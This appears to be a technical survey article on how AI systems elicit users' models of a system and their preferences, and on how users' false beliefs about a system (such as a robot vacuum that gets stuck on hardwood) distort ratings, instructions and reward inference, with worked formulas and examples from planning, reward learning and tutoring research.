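# Model elicitation, preference elicitation and reward uncertainty when users are mistaken about the AI system

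## What can a user be wrong about when instructing an AI system?

An AI system that works for someone has to learn what that person wants, and few people can write it down completely. Elicitation means getting information about a person's model of a task, preferences or goal by asking them questions or by interpreting their feedback, such as ratings, corrections and plans. Researchers in robotics, automated planning and machine learning have built many elicitation methods. However, users may be mistaken about the system they are instructing.

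Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that works on most floors but may get stuck on hardwood, which is too slippery for it to grip. The living room has a hardwood floor, so the robot cleans most of the house but skips that room. The owner, who doesn't know about the problem, gives this a low rating, though an owner who understood the robot would have given a high one. A program that learns from the ratings could easily infer that the owner cares far more about the living room than about the rest of the house. More ratings won't correct this error, because the owner will mark the robot down every time it skips the room. The owner may also rate the robot too highly. If they think it is designed to clean only one room at a time, they may give a high rating when it is stuck in the living room and slowly getting it clean.

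Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argue in *Goal Alignment* that existing methods for eliciting models and preferences, and for resolving uncertainty about a user's reward function (a rule that scores states or actions), cannot use what people say when they hold false beliefs about the system. They reason that such beliefs skew everything a user tells the system, so the system has to reinterpret that information based on how the user's beliefs differ from its own model, which these methods don't allow.

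### States, actions and dynamics

A state describes whatever matters to the task at one moment. For example, the vacuum is in the hall, the kitchen is clean, and the living room is dirty. An action is something the system can do, such as driving through the living-room door. The dynamics are the rules that determine which state follows when the system takes an action. They include what the system is able to do, such as the fact that the vacuum loses its grip on hardwood.

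A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, such as cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the bedroom and returning to the charger. A policy specifies an action for every state the system might be in, so a robot vacuum with a policy still has an action to take if someone has shut the kitchen door. What the system should achieve is commonly written as a goal or a reward function. A goal is a condition on the final state, for instance that the kitchen and bedroom are clean, and places no other constraints on the system. A reward function assigns a number to states or actions, say one point for each clean room and minus ten for getting stuck, and the system tries to maximise the total over time. Unlike a goal, which a state either meets or doesn't, a reward function allows trade-offs.

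Work that uses goals usually writes the task as a planning model, in the form that Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, set out. The model lists facts that may be true or false, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the system can take it), add effects (facts it makes true) and delete effects (facts it makes false). For a household robot, "climb the ladder" might need the ladder to stand at the cupboard. It would add the fact that the robot is within reach of the top shelf and delete the fact that the robot is on the floor. If the state $s$ is the set of facts that now hold, and it contains all the preconditions of action $a$, the next state is

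$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

Ten facts already allow $2^{10}$, or 1,024, states. In this notation, a user who mistakenly leaves out a precondition thinks the system can do more than it can, and one who leaves out a delete effect misses a side effect.

Work that uses rewards usually writes the task as a Markov decision process. This has states, actions, a reward function $R$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The transition function holds the dynamics, and it can express chance: the vacuum might slip on hardwood six times in ten. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the best total that the system can expect from there on,

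$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

For each action, the agent considers the possible outcomes and averages the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. It then takes the action with the highest average.

### How a system reads a choice

People do not always pick the best option. Most reward-learning methods allow for this with noisy-rational choice, the model in which people pick better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person with reward function $r$ picks option $c$ from a set $C$, when each option corresponds to one definite behaviour, in a form equivalent to

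$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward of the behaviour that the option stands for. In a common variant, the options are single actions, and the value of each includes everything that follows from it. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliable the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option. A system under reward uncertainty has several candidate reward functions and does not know which is the user's. It applies Bayes' rule to the formula, giving more weight to the candidates under which the observed choice was likely.

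Jeon and colleagues show that many kinds of feedback can be interpreted as choices. Someone who compares two behaviours chooses between them. Pushing a robot's arm counts as choosing one change to its path over all the other changes the person could have made. Switching a robot off counts as preferring what it had done so far, followed by standing still, to what it was about to do.

The Boltzmann formula is still the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, according to Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. It is also the standard assumption when learning from people's comparisons of language-model outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the usual practice as using one fixed $\beta$ to represent all the noise in the feedback. Under the formula, the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their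 values, whatever else is on offer, and Pitis notes that this fails when some options are near-duplicates. If someone likes tea and coffee equally, the formula predicts that they will choose coffee half the time. If coffee in a red cup and coffee in a blue cup are offered as separate options alongside tea, it predicts that they will choose coffee two times in three.

### What the false belief is about

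The system's model consists of the dynamics and starting state it plans with. The user's model of the system is what the user believes about these, and a belief is false if it differs from the system's model. This definition treats the system's model as true for convenience. In practice that model can also be wrong, as when a robot has a bad map, and the user may then be right.

The vacuum's owner is wrong about the system's abilities. People can make the same kind of error when they control a system directly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions people who operate a robot arm without knowing its interface or dynamics. They steer it badly, and the robot infers the wrong goal from their movements.

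A user can also be wrong about the current situation while knowing exactly what the system can do. For example, someone might send a robot to a coffee machine without knowing that the machine broke this morning. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a similar mistake in a case that involves no AI system. A woman takes a long route and ends up at a vegetarian café. She may have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route, she may have been wandering, or she may have wanted to eat at the noodle shop and not known that it had closed. In that last explanation, the belief and the preference depend on each other. Her route makes most sense if she was sure the shop was open and also liked its noodles a great deal, but if she did not think it was open, her route is no evidence of whether she liked the noodles.

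A user can also be wrong about how the system will act on an instruction. Mechergui and Sreedharan imagine a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot looks for the shortest plan that produces tea, so it takes the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user had good leaves in mind. This can happen even when the user is right about the robot's abilities and the contents of the kitchen, if they don't foresee which of many valid plans the robot will choose. Reminding users to be thorough would not help much, because people leave out what they cannot imagine going otherwise. Nobody asking for tea specifies, for example, that it should contain water. The belief that a vacuum does one room at a time by design is also partly a failure to foresee how the system will act. Whether such a failure counts as a false belief in the strict sense depends on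 its source, since it can come from a wrong model of the system or from a right model and too little thought.

### Other reasons for a strange answer

An odd rating or instruction can have causes other than a false belief. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) separates the possible causes by sorting human errors by the part of the value equation that each one changes.

Random error changes the maximum, as in noisy-rational choice, where the person works out the values correctly but sometimes picks a worse action. A false belief about the dynamics changes $T$. Chan and colleagues, for example, model the illusion of control by raising each transition probability to a power $n$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. With $n = 3$, a person treats a 60 per cent chance as 77 per cent. Poor reasoning can leave $T$ unchanged but alter how far ahead the person looks, either through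 a smaller $\gamma$ or by stopping the calculation after a few steps. An owner who knows that hardwood traps the vacuum, but thinks only of the patch of floor it will clean first, makes this kind of mistake. Hong and colleagues likewise treat false internal dynamics and short-sightedness as separate biases.

An unusual preference, such as wanting the vacuum to stay out of the living room because a baby sleeps there, changes $R$ and is not an error. Chan and colleagues also count some distortions of reward as irrational, such as giving losses extra weight. But they point out that a person with a distorted reward acts exactly like a person who has a different reward, so we cannot tell from the equation whether loss aversion is a mistake or a preference.

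Lowering $\beta$ to treat a false belief as extra noise does not account for its effect on the user's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flat has five rooms, the owner's reward is one point per clean room, and the vacuum asks whether to enter the living room or skip it. Skipping it leaves four clean rooms. The owner expects entering it to give five, but the robot would get stuck with one room done. At $\beta = 1$, the formula with the owner's beliefs gives "enter" a probability of $e^5/(e^5 + e^4)$, about 73 per cent. With the robot's true dynamics it gives $e^1/(e^1 + e^4)$, about 5 per cent. Lowering $\beta$ raises that second figure towards 50 per cent but never past it, so assuming a more careless owner cannot make "enter" the more likely answer for someone who wants clean rooms. A more careful owner gives the wrong answer more often, saying "enter" 95 per cent of the time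 at $\beta = 3$.

Simulations give similar results. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested fitting $\beta$ to simulated people with various biases. This improved the inferred rewards for short-sighted people but not for optimists, whose error is in the transition function. The best-fitting $\beta$ for optimists also varied more between reward functions, so a value fitted to one transferred less well to another. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the starting guess. Modelling the right type of bias, with only a rough idea of its strength, worked better than assuming noise. They too used simulated people, because an experimenter cannot assign someone a single bias and has no independent record of a real person's reward function. Real users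 probably combine several of these errors, which makes their rewards harder to infer.

### The user's model as an object in its own right

If the user's beliefs can reverse the meaning of an answer, a system needs some way to represent those beliefs. Human-aware AI is a framework built around that idea. It grew out of work on explaining the behaviour of robots and planning software. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) already made the framework's central claim that a system working with people should plan using both its own model of the world and the person's model of the system's goals and capabilities.

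Sreedharan and colleagues write the system's own model as $\mathcal{M}^R$ and the user's model of the system as $\mathcal{M}^R_h$. Both have the same form, each with its own actions, starting state, goal and costs, so a program can make a plan in one and check what that plan would do in the other. The system should be able to carry out any plan made in its own model. The user's model describes only what the user expects, so a plan that works in it may be impossible in reality. The system can't access the user's model directly and must work with an estimate.

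In one of their illustrations, a robot takes a roundabout path across a grid because its protruding arm might hit a wall on the straight path. An observer who does not know about the arm sees a pointless detour. Under the framework, the robot can either take the path the observer expects, if that is feasible, or explain the arm. Mechergui and Sreedharan apply the framework in reverse, using the user's model to work out what the user meant by an instruction.

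In *Human-Aware AI*, Sreedharan (2023) lists three kinds of mismatch between a system and its user. The vacuum and the protruding arm are examples of a knowledge mismatch, in which one side has facts about the task that the other lacks. A mismatch of inferential capability can remain even when both sides know the same facts. For example, a beginner who has learned all the rules of chess may still not see why a chess program's move is good. In a vocabulary mismatch, the two sides describe the world in different terms. A system that learned from raw images may rely on internal features the user has no words for. Sreedharan and colleagues describe methods that train classifiers to recognise concepts the user supplies, so that the system can restate its model in those concepts. Mechergui and Sreedharan set the vocabulary problem aside, as does most work in this line. Their user and robot share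 one list of possible facts, but can disagree about which are true at the start and about what the robot's actions require and change.

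## How does a system find out what model a person has in mind?

A system has to find out what a user's false beliefs are before it can account for them. Some model elicitation methods are designed to learn how the world or a machine really works, and treat the person as an expert on it. Others are designed to learn what the person believes, whether or not it is true.

Whether a mistaken answer is useful depends on what the program is trying to learn. Suppose the owner of the robot vacuum wrongly says that it can clean the living room. This answer is an error in the data if the program is trying to learn what the vacuum can do, but it is correct data if the program is trying to learn what the owner believes. In the second case, filtering the answer out would remove evidence of that belief.

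*Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning* (Grover, Smith and Kambhampati, 2020) is about eliciting a person's beliefs. In its example, a company replaces a robot that could drive around in any posture with one that may topple when it turns unless it lowers its torso and tucks its arm in. A teammate who assumes the new robot works like the old one could damage it, so the robot needs to find out which of these rules the teammate knows. The robot may already know the correct rules, but the teammate's version may differ.

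### Four models and four plans

The robot starts from an annotated model, which is a planning model with some entries marked as uncertain. Each uncertain precondition or effect may or may not be in the teammate's model, so $n$ of them give $2^n$ candidate models. Sreedharan and colleagues use the same representation and give each uncertain entry $f$ a probability $p(f)$. The probability of a candidate model $M$ is then

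$$P(M) = \prod_{f \in M} p(f) \prod_{f \notin M} \bigl(1 - p(f)\bigr),$$

where $f$ ranges over the uncertain entries. If the robot gives a 30 per cent chance that the teammate knows about lowering the torso and a 40 per cent chance that they know about tucking the arm, the chance that they know both is 12 per cent. This treats the two as independent, which is doubtful if both rules are on the same page of the manual.

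In the example, the action "move" takes the robot from one room to another. It definitely requires the robot to be in the first room, and it may also require the robot to be crouching, its hand to be tucked, or both. The actions "crouch" and "tuck" achieve these conditions. A question consists of a starting state and a goal. Here the robot is in room A, upright with its arm out, and the teammate has to say how it should get to room B. Grover and colleagues assume that people give the shortest plan that works in their own model, so each of the four candidate models leads to a different plan, and the teammate's answer shows which model they have.

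| Preconditions of "move" in the teammate's model | Plan the teammate gives |
|---|---|
| Neither | move |
| Crouching only | crouch, move |
| Hand tucked only | tuck, move |
| Both | crouch, tuck, move |

The example contains a slip, because in the paper's list of actions "tuck" also makes the robot crouch. A teammate who believes in both preconditions would then answer "tuck, move", which is shorter than the plan in the last row. Someone who believes only in the crouching precondition could give the same answer, since "tuck" satisfies it as well as "crouch" does. The plan "tuck, move" would therefore fit three of the four models. The table works as intended if "tuck" affects only the hand.

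### Choosing a question that settles something

With ten uncertain entries there are 1,024 candidates, and the number of possible starting states and goals is far larger. Grover and colleagues avoid searching through them all by working with two extreme models. The most constrained model includes every uncertain precondition and delete effect, and none of the uncertain add effects. The most relaxed model does the opposite. Anything that works in the constrained model works in all the candidates, so for any question the cost of the teammate's best plan lies between the two extremes:

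$$C^*_{\text{relaxed}} \le C^*_{\text{teammate}} \le C^*_{\text{constrained}}.$$

A distinguishing query is a question whose answer depends on whether one particular uncertain entry is in the teammate's model. The action with that entry has to be a landmark, meaning that every plan that reaches the goal includes it. If a conveyor belt also ran from room A to room B, the teammate could answer with a plan that uses the belt. That plan would work whatever they believed about "move", so the robot would learn nothing about the uncertain preconditions. The simplest way to make an action a landmark is to set its effects as the goal, although this fails if other actions can produce the same effects more efficiently.

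The slip with "tuck" shows that an answer can be ambiguous even when the action being tested is a landmark. Every plan in that example includes "move", but one action supplies both preconditions. The system can avoid this by making the other uncertain preconditions true from the start, which isolates the entry in question. If the robot is already crouching in room A, "move" on its own means the teammate doesn't think the hand has to be tucked, and "tuck, move" means they do. This works even with the paper's version of "tuck".

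The teammate can answer with a whole plan or with yes or no. If the robot had no "tuck" action, it could ask whether it can get from room A to room B when it starts out crouching with its arm out. A "no" would mean the teammate believes in the tucking rule. If "tuck" exists, the answer is yes whether or not the teammate believes in the rule, so the robot instead proposes the plan "move" and asks whether it would work.

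A system could ask someone who thinks in terms of preconditions to state them, as Grover and colleagues suggest for experts. Sreedharan and colleagues also use direct questions, in a rescue scenario where a commander outside a damaged building supervises a robot inside it. The robot is unsure about four items in the commander's model, including whether certain paths are open, which gives sixteen possible models. It can ask whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed. If a yes leaves only models in which the robot's plan already makes sense, the robot stops asking. It only has to justify its plan, so it does not need to know which model is right.

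### How many questions it takes

Grover and colleagues tested their method on four standard planning problems: stacking blocks, operating a planetary rover, pointing satellites and flying passengers between cities. They used the standard version of each problem as the person's model, marked some of its real conditions as uncertain and added an equal number of false ones. They averaged the results over ten runs. The ranges below show how the results varied across the problems, and only the rover and satellite tests went up to ten unknowns.

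| Uncertain entries | Candidate models | Average questions | Seconds to generate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 3.7–3.8 | 1.8–2.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 5.4–5.6 | 5.6–7.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 7.3–7.4 | 12.2–13.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.3–9.4 | 25.6–29.5 |

The number of questions grows with the number of unknowns, not the number of candidate models. Yes-or-no questions can't do much better, since $n$ answers can separate at most $2^n$ models. The small saving came from merging questions so that one whole plan settled two unknowns, as in the table of four plans. In about half of the questions, the person was asked to check a proposed plan. A larger environment added little time. With six unknowns in the rover problem, going from 8 objects to 29 raised the time from 7.9 to 9.1 seconds.

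No people took part in the experiment. The answers came from the benchmark models, so the results show that the questions identify a model when the answers are perfect, but not that people could answer them.

The two most important assumptions are that the person's model is among the candidates and that the person plans optimally. The first fails if the teammate believes that the robot can't cross a doorway without a remote control, and this belief is not on the robot's list. They will then reject the plan "move" for a reason the robot can't represent, and the robot will conclude that they believe in the tucking rule. The second fails if a careful teammate tucks the arm out of habit, without thinking it necessary. The robot would again credit them with a belief they don't have. Asking people to check a plan probably makes the second assumption less of a problem, because they only need to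 judge whether the plan would work. The person and the robot also have to share a vocabulary of facts and actions.

### Working from behaviour instead

Asking people questions takes up their time, and their behaviour may already contain some of the answer. In *Model Recognition as Planning*, Aineto, Jiménez and colleagues (2019) start with a set of candidate models and an incomplete record $O$ of what an agent did. They look for the model $M$ that best explains $O$, which by Bayes' rule is the one with the highest $P(O \mid M)\,P(M)$.

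The exact value of $P(O \mid M)$ is out of reach, because a model may be able to produce infinitely many courses of events that fit the record. The method instead counts how many edits the model would need before it could produce the record and reach the goal. An edit inserts or deletes one precondition or effect. If $d$ is the smallest number of edits needed, $N$ is the number of possible edits and $p$ is the probability of each one, then the method scores the model by

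$$p^{d}(1-p)^{N-d}, \qquad p < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.1$, each extra edit makes a model nine times less likely. If all the candidates were equally likely at the start, the one that needs the fewest edits ends up the most likely.

An ordinary planning program can count the edits by treating them as actions taken before the robot's own. In one example, a robot moves right on even rows of a grid and left on odd rows. Aineto and colleagues broke the model by removing the preconditions of "move right" and swapping its effects. The record contained only the robot's start and end positions, (0, 0) and (2, 1). The program made seven edits, inserting three preconditions, deleting two effects and inserting two others. It then moved the robot three cells right, one up and one left. The planning program they used does not guarantee the smallest possible number of edits.

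The tests used simulated behaviour, and the records never included the actions. In a test with five candidate models that each generate a different pattern of letters, the method classified all 100 strings correctly. A harder test had eight ways of sweeping a five-by-five grid. The method could not tell them apart when only the first and last states were visible. It classified half of the cases correctly once each fact about the states in between had a 10 per cent chance of being visible, and at least seven of the eight from 40 per cent upwards.

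The method would have trouble with a mistaken person. In these tests, the model that produced the behaviour also determined what happened next, but a person with a false belief acts on one model while the outcome follows another. If the teammate sends the new robot off with its arm out and it topples, the record includes the fall. A model that explains this record must include toppling, which the teammate did not expect. The method would then recover what the robot does rather than what the teammate believes, unless it worked from the events the teammate had imagined.

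It would also have trouble with unnecessary caution. A record of "tuck, move" fits a model that requires a tucked hand and a model without that rule equally well, and neither needs any edits. Grover and colleagues can tell these models apart because they assume that people leave out unnecessary steps.

Learning from people's own behaviour has a further limit. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people's past behaviour generally reveals their model of their own task, which need not match their model of the robot. If someone climbs a ladder to reach the tea, the system can't tell from this whether they think the robot could climb it. The system would learn more about their model of the robot by watching them control it, but would then have to work out their goal at the same time.

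### Tracing what a student knows

Teaching software has long had to estimate what a student knows. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes a program that teaches students to code. It contains several hundred rules for writing correct programs and keeps a running estimate of the probability that the student has learned each one.

Each answer changes the estimate in two steps. Let $L$ be the current probability that the student knows the rule, $G$ the chance of guessing right without knowing it, and $S$ the chance of slipping up despite knowing it. In the form that Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, give, Bayes' rule first produces

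$$L_{\text{right}} = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S) + (1-L)G}, \qquad L_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{L\,S}{L\,S + (1-L)(1-G)}.$$

The second step allows for the possibility that the student learned the rule from the exercise. If $T$ is the chance of this, and $L_{\text{obs}}$ is whichever of the two results applies, the new estimate is

$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{obs}} + (1 - L_{\text{obs}})\,T.$$

*BEAGLE* (2026), which uses the method to simulate learners, takes $L = 0.10$, $T = 0.25$, $S = 0.05$ and $G = 0.20$ as standard values. After one correct answer, the first step gives $0.095/(0.095 + 0.180)$, or about 0.35, and the second raises it to 0.51. Three correct answers in a row bring the estimate to 0.98. A wrong first answer also raises the estimate, from 0.10 to about 0.26, because the allowance for learning adds more than the mistake subtracts.

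The tutor kept setting exercises until every rule reached 0.95. In a class of 25, students needed an average of 23 exercises beyond the 40 required. Predicted accuracy correlated with the students' actual accuracy at 0.71 over 203 steps. But students who needed more exercises did worse on the quiz afterwards (a correlation of −0.44), even though the tutor had counted every student as having mastered the material.

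Corbett and Anderson suggest several explanations, one being that some students had learned different rules from the ones in the program. In Lisp, the programming language taught in the course, a list can contain other lists, but the early exercises used only simple ones. A student with an everyday idea of a list could get these right, and the tutor would count the correct rule as learned.

Knowledge tracing therefore describes the person, but only by how much of the correct model they have. It could show that the vacuum's owner doesn't know about the hardwood problem, but not that they believe the robot does one room at a time by design, because the correct model contains no such rule.

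The method is still among the most widely used in tutoring systems, according to Pradhan and colleagues. Newer versions account for forgetting, which the 1992 tutor did not. Different parameter values can fit the same answers equally well, so a good fit does not prove that the software's model of the student is correct.

### Elicitation with language models

A language model can draft the preconditions and effects of actions from an ordinary description, which removes much of the work of building a planning model. The survey *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) covers many programs that do this. One way to test such a program is to have a language model describe a correct planning model in words, then check whether the program can rebuild the original from that description. This test counts any difference from the original as an error.

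This work mostly tries to find the true model rather than the one a person has in mind. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) uses example problems, their plans and their landmarks to correct a language model's draft. If the person who wrote the description behind the draft had a false belief about the system, and the example plans were sound, these corrections would tend to remove that belief from the draft. In *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025), graduate students in AI and robotics worked with an AI system on a planning model. The system's drafts passed basic checks but often lacked proper preconditions, and the students used their expertise to find such faults.

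*Asking the Right Questions* (2019) questions an AI agent, rather than a person, to learn that agent's actual model. For example, it might ask a delivery agent what would happen if the agent loaded the same package into a truck twice. The agent replies that it could carry out only the first step and describes the state in which it got stuck. Grover and colleagues chose simpler answers because they thought this much detail would overwhelm a human teammate.

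Language models can also be used to look for a person's mistaken beliefs without a list of candidates. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees an error message about a missing package and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. The researchers studied real conversations with software agents and judged about 47 per cent of users' instructions to be incomplete or incorrect. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1 per cent of those cases.

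The benchmark has 390 invented cases, in which a language model has to describe the user's belief in its own words and propose a solution. Telling the models to infer the user's beliefs and background and to use them in the solution improved most solution scores. GPT-5.6-Sol scored an average of 13 points higher with these instructions than when it was only asked for a solution. One language model wrote the beliefs in these cases and another graded the answers, though its grades for beliefs agreed with those of human experts 87 per cent of the time. The mistaken beliefs are about the task, such as which packages are installed, and not about what the AI system can do.

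Mechergui and Sreedharan describe Grover's method, Aineto's method and knowledge tracing as unable to use information from people with false beliefs about the system. This is too strong for Grover's method, which is designed partly to find such beliefs. But Grover's method stops once it has identified the teammate's model, and has no step that uses the model to work out what the teammate wants.

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) study that later step by having language models try to identify a simulated user's hidden goals. The language models asked questions only when the prompt told them to. The prompt already contained the user's model, so the language models did not have to find out what the user believed.

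## How does a system find out what a person wants?

Preference elicitation comes from decision theory, where a utility function assigns every possible outcome a number for how much a person wants it. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, considers a computer that has to make one decision for a user. It has a fixed list of decisions and knows the probability $\Pr_d(s)$ that decision $d$ leads to outcome $s$. The user's utility $u(s)$ runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and the expected utility of a decision is

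$$EU(d, u) = \sum_s \Pr\nolimits_d(s)\, u(s).$$

Boutilier treats the effects of the decisions as known and only $u$ as unknown, and notes that these effects can be the same for different users while their utilities vary widely.

People find it hard to put a number on an outcome, so the classic method is to offer them a choice called the standard gamble. Suppose the best outcome for the owner of the robot vacuum is that every room is clean, with a utility of 1, and the worst is that every room is dirty, with a utility of 0. The robot asks whether the owner would rather have every room clean except the living room, for certain, or take a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and otherwise get the worst. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.7, so an owner who turns it down gives the certain outcome a utility of at least 0.7. Asking again at 80 or 90 per cent narrows the range.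 Boutilier also allows for mistakes, and in most of the tests assumes that 3 per cent of answers are wrong.

### Easier ways to ask

Most real choices involve several attributes. *Survey of Preference Elicitation Methods* (Chen and Pu, 2004) describes a procedure that scores each attribute separately and adds up the weighted scores. This works if the person's ranking of some attributes never depends on the levels of the others.

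In their example, someone wants a flat within 60 minutes' walk of work and between 10 and 30 square metres in size. A 60-minute walk scores 0 and no walk scores 1. The interviewer asks for the walking time at which shortening the walk from 60 minutes to that time is worth as much as shortening it from that time to zero. The person says 40 minutes, which therefore scores 0.5. Dividing each half in the same way gives 15 minutes a score of 0.75 and 48 minutes a score of 0.25, and the same questions about size give 18 square metres a score of 0.5. The person then judges that 10 square metres at 20 minutes is as good as 30 square metres at 60 minutes, though they feel "awfully woozy" about it. Chen and Pu use this judgement to calculate a weight of 0.61 for distance and 0.39 for size. A flat of 18 square metres at 15 minutes then scores $0.61 \times 0.75 + 0.39 \times 0.5$, or about 0.65, and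 one of 30 square metres at 40 minutes scores about 0.70. The procedure takes at least $5n - 1$ questions for $n$ attributes, so ten attributes need at least 49.

The analytic hierarchy process converts verbal comparisons, such as "A is more important than B", to numbers on a scale from 1 to 9. In Chen and Pu's example, flat A beats flat B on price by a factor of 6, B beats C by 4, and A beats C by 8. The method turns these into price scores of 0.754, 0.181 and 0.065. If the judgements were perfectly consistent, A would beat C by 24 (6 × 4). The method requires an inconsistency ratio below 10 per cent, and the standard formula gives about 12 per cent here, so an interviewer would have to ask again.

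Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, represent preferences without numbers. People say what they prefer, all else being equal, and what that preference depends on. Suppose a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup. This is enough to rank all four dinners from best to worst: fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, vegetable with white.

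Other systems show people options and let them ask for changes. A user of the Entree restaurant guide could name a restaurant they liked in Los Angeles, get a similar one in Chicago, and press a "Less $$" button for something cheaper. Collaborative filtering predicts a person's tastes from the ratings of people who have liked the same things.

Chen and Pu also distinguish between asking customers about features and asking about needs. Someone buying a camera might ask for at least four megapixels, or might say that they want to take baby pictures. They mention an argument for asking novices about their needs. A customer who asks for four megapixels is relying on a belief about how megapixels affect a photograph, and may be wrong about that even when they know what they want to photograph.

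### What a question is worth

Forty-nine questions are too many to ask the owner of a vacuum cleaner. Boutilier points out that a good decision rarely requires knowing the whole utility function. The utility of an outcome that can't happen doesn't matter, and some other details aren't worth the effort of finding out.

*Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) applies this reasoning to a robot that knows its dynamics but not its operator's reward function. The robot starts with candidate reward functions and a prior $\psi(r)$, the probability it gives to each candidate before asking anything. Each policy $\pi$ has a value $V_r^\pi$ under each candidate. If the robot asks nothing, its best choice is the policy with the highest average value, $\sum_r \psi(r) V_r^\pi$.

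Here is an example with invented numbers. The flat has five rooms. The robot can clean every room except the living room, or it can spend its whole battery slowly cleaning the living room. The "even" reward function gives 1 point for each clean room. The "living-room" reward function gives 10 points for a clean living room and 1 point for each other clean room. The robot assigns a 70 per cent probability to the even reward function.

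| Policy | Even reward (70%) | Living-room reward (30%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the living room | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Clean only the living room | 1 | 10 | 3.7 |

If it doesn't ask, the robot skips the living room and expects 4 points. Suppose it asks the owner to choose between coming home to four clean rooms with a dirty living room, and coming home to a clean living room with four dirty rooms. The robot needs a likelihood $P(a \mid q, r)$, which is the chance that an owner with reward function $r$ gives answer $a$ to query $q$. If owners answer this question without error, the likelihood is 1 for the answer that fits their reward function and 0 for the other. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

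$$\psi(r \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid q, r)\,\psi(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(a \mid q, r')\,\psi(r')}.$$

After this question, the robot knows which reward function is right and can plan again. There is a 70 per cent chance that it will skip the living room and score 4, and a 30 per cent chance that it will clean the living room and score 10, for an average of 5.8. The value of information is the expected gain over acting without the answer:

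$$VOI(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, \max_\pi \sum_r \psi(r \mid a)\, V_r^\pi \;-\; \max_\pi \sum_r \psi(r)\, V_r^\pi = 5.8 - 4 = 1.8.$$

The robot could instead ask, "Is the living room important to you?" Owners with the even reward function might say yes 40 per cent of the time, since every room matters to them, and owners with the living-room one 90 per cent of the time. The chance of a yes is then $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.9$, or 55 per cent. A yes raises the probability of the living-room reward function from 30 to 49 per cent, which makes cleaning only the living room worth about 5.4, so the robot switches to that plan. A no lowers the probability to about 7 per cent, and the robot keeps its original plan. The expected reward over both answers is 4.78, which is 0.78 more than without the question. If the annoyance of answering is as bad for the owner as losing 1 point, the robot should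 ask about the two states of the flat but not whether the living room is important.

An informative question can also be worth nothing, if no answer would change what the robot does. Suppose owners with the living-room reward function said yes 80 per cent of the time and the other owners said yes 70 per cent of the time. A yes would then raise the probability of the living-room reward function to 33 per cent. Cleaning only the living room would be worth 3.96, which is still less than 4, so the robot wouldn't do it whatever the owner said. Zhang and colleagues choose queries for their effect on the plan, not for how much uncertainty they remove.

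### Planning the whole interview

A system that considers only one question at a time can miss the value of a series of questions. Boutilier constructs a case with six outcomes in a ring. The user gives two neighbouring outcomes utilities of 0.9 to 1 and the rest at most 0.1, but the system doesn't know which two. It can choose among six decisions that each give an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes, or a seventh that guarantees a separate, safe outcome with a utility of about 0.75.

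After the user says whether they like outcome 1, at least two pairs remain possible. The best of the six gambles is then worth about 0.73, so the system would still choose the safe outcome. No single question changes the decision, so a program that looks only one question ahead assigns every question a value of zero and asks nothing. But two or three questions would identify the pair and lead to a decision worth about 0.95. Subtracting 0.02 per question, as Boutilier does, and ignoring errors and discounting, the net gain is about 0.15.

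To find such series, Boutilier treats the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the system can't see the true state. The hidden state here is the user's utility function, which never changes. The system can ask a question at a cost $c(q)$, which updates its belief $P$ about the utility function, or make a decision, which ends the interview. The value of having belief $P$ is

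$$V(P) = \max\Bigl\{\max_d EU(d, P),\;\; \max_q \Bigl[-c(q) + \gamma \sum_a \Pr(a \mid q, P)\, V(P_a)\Bigr]\Bigr\},$$

where $EU(d, P)$ averages over the possible utility functions and $P_a$ is the belief after answer $a$.

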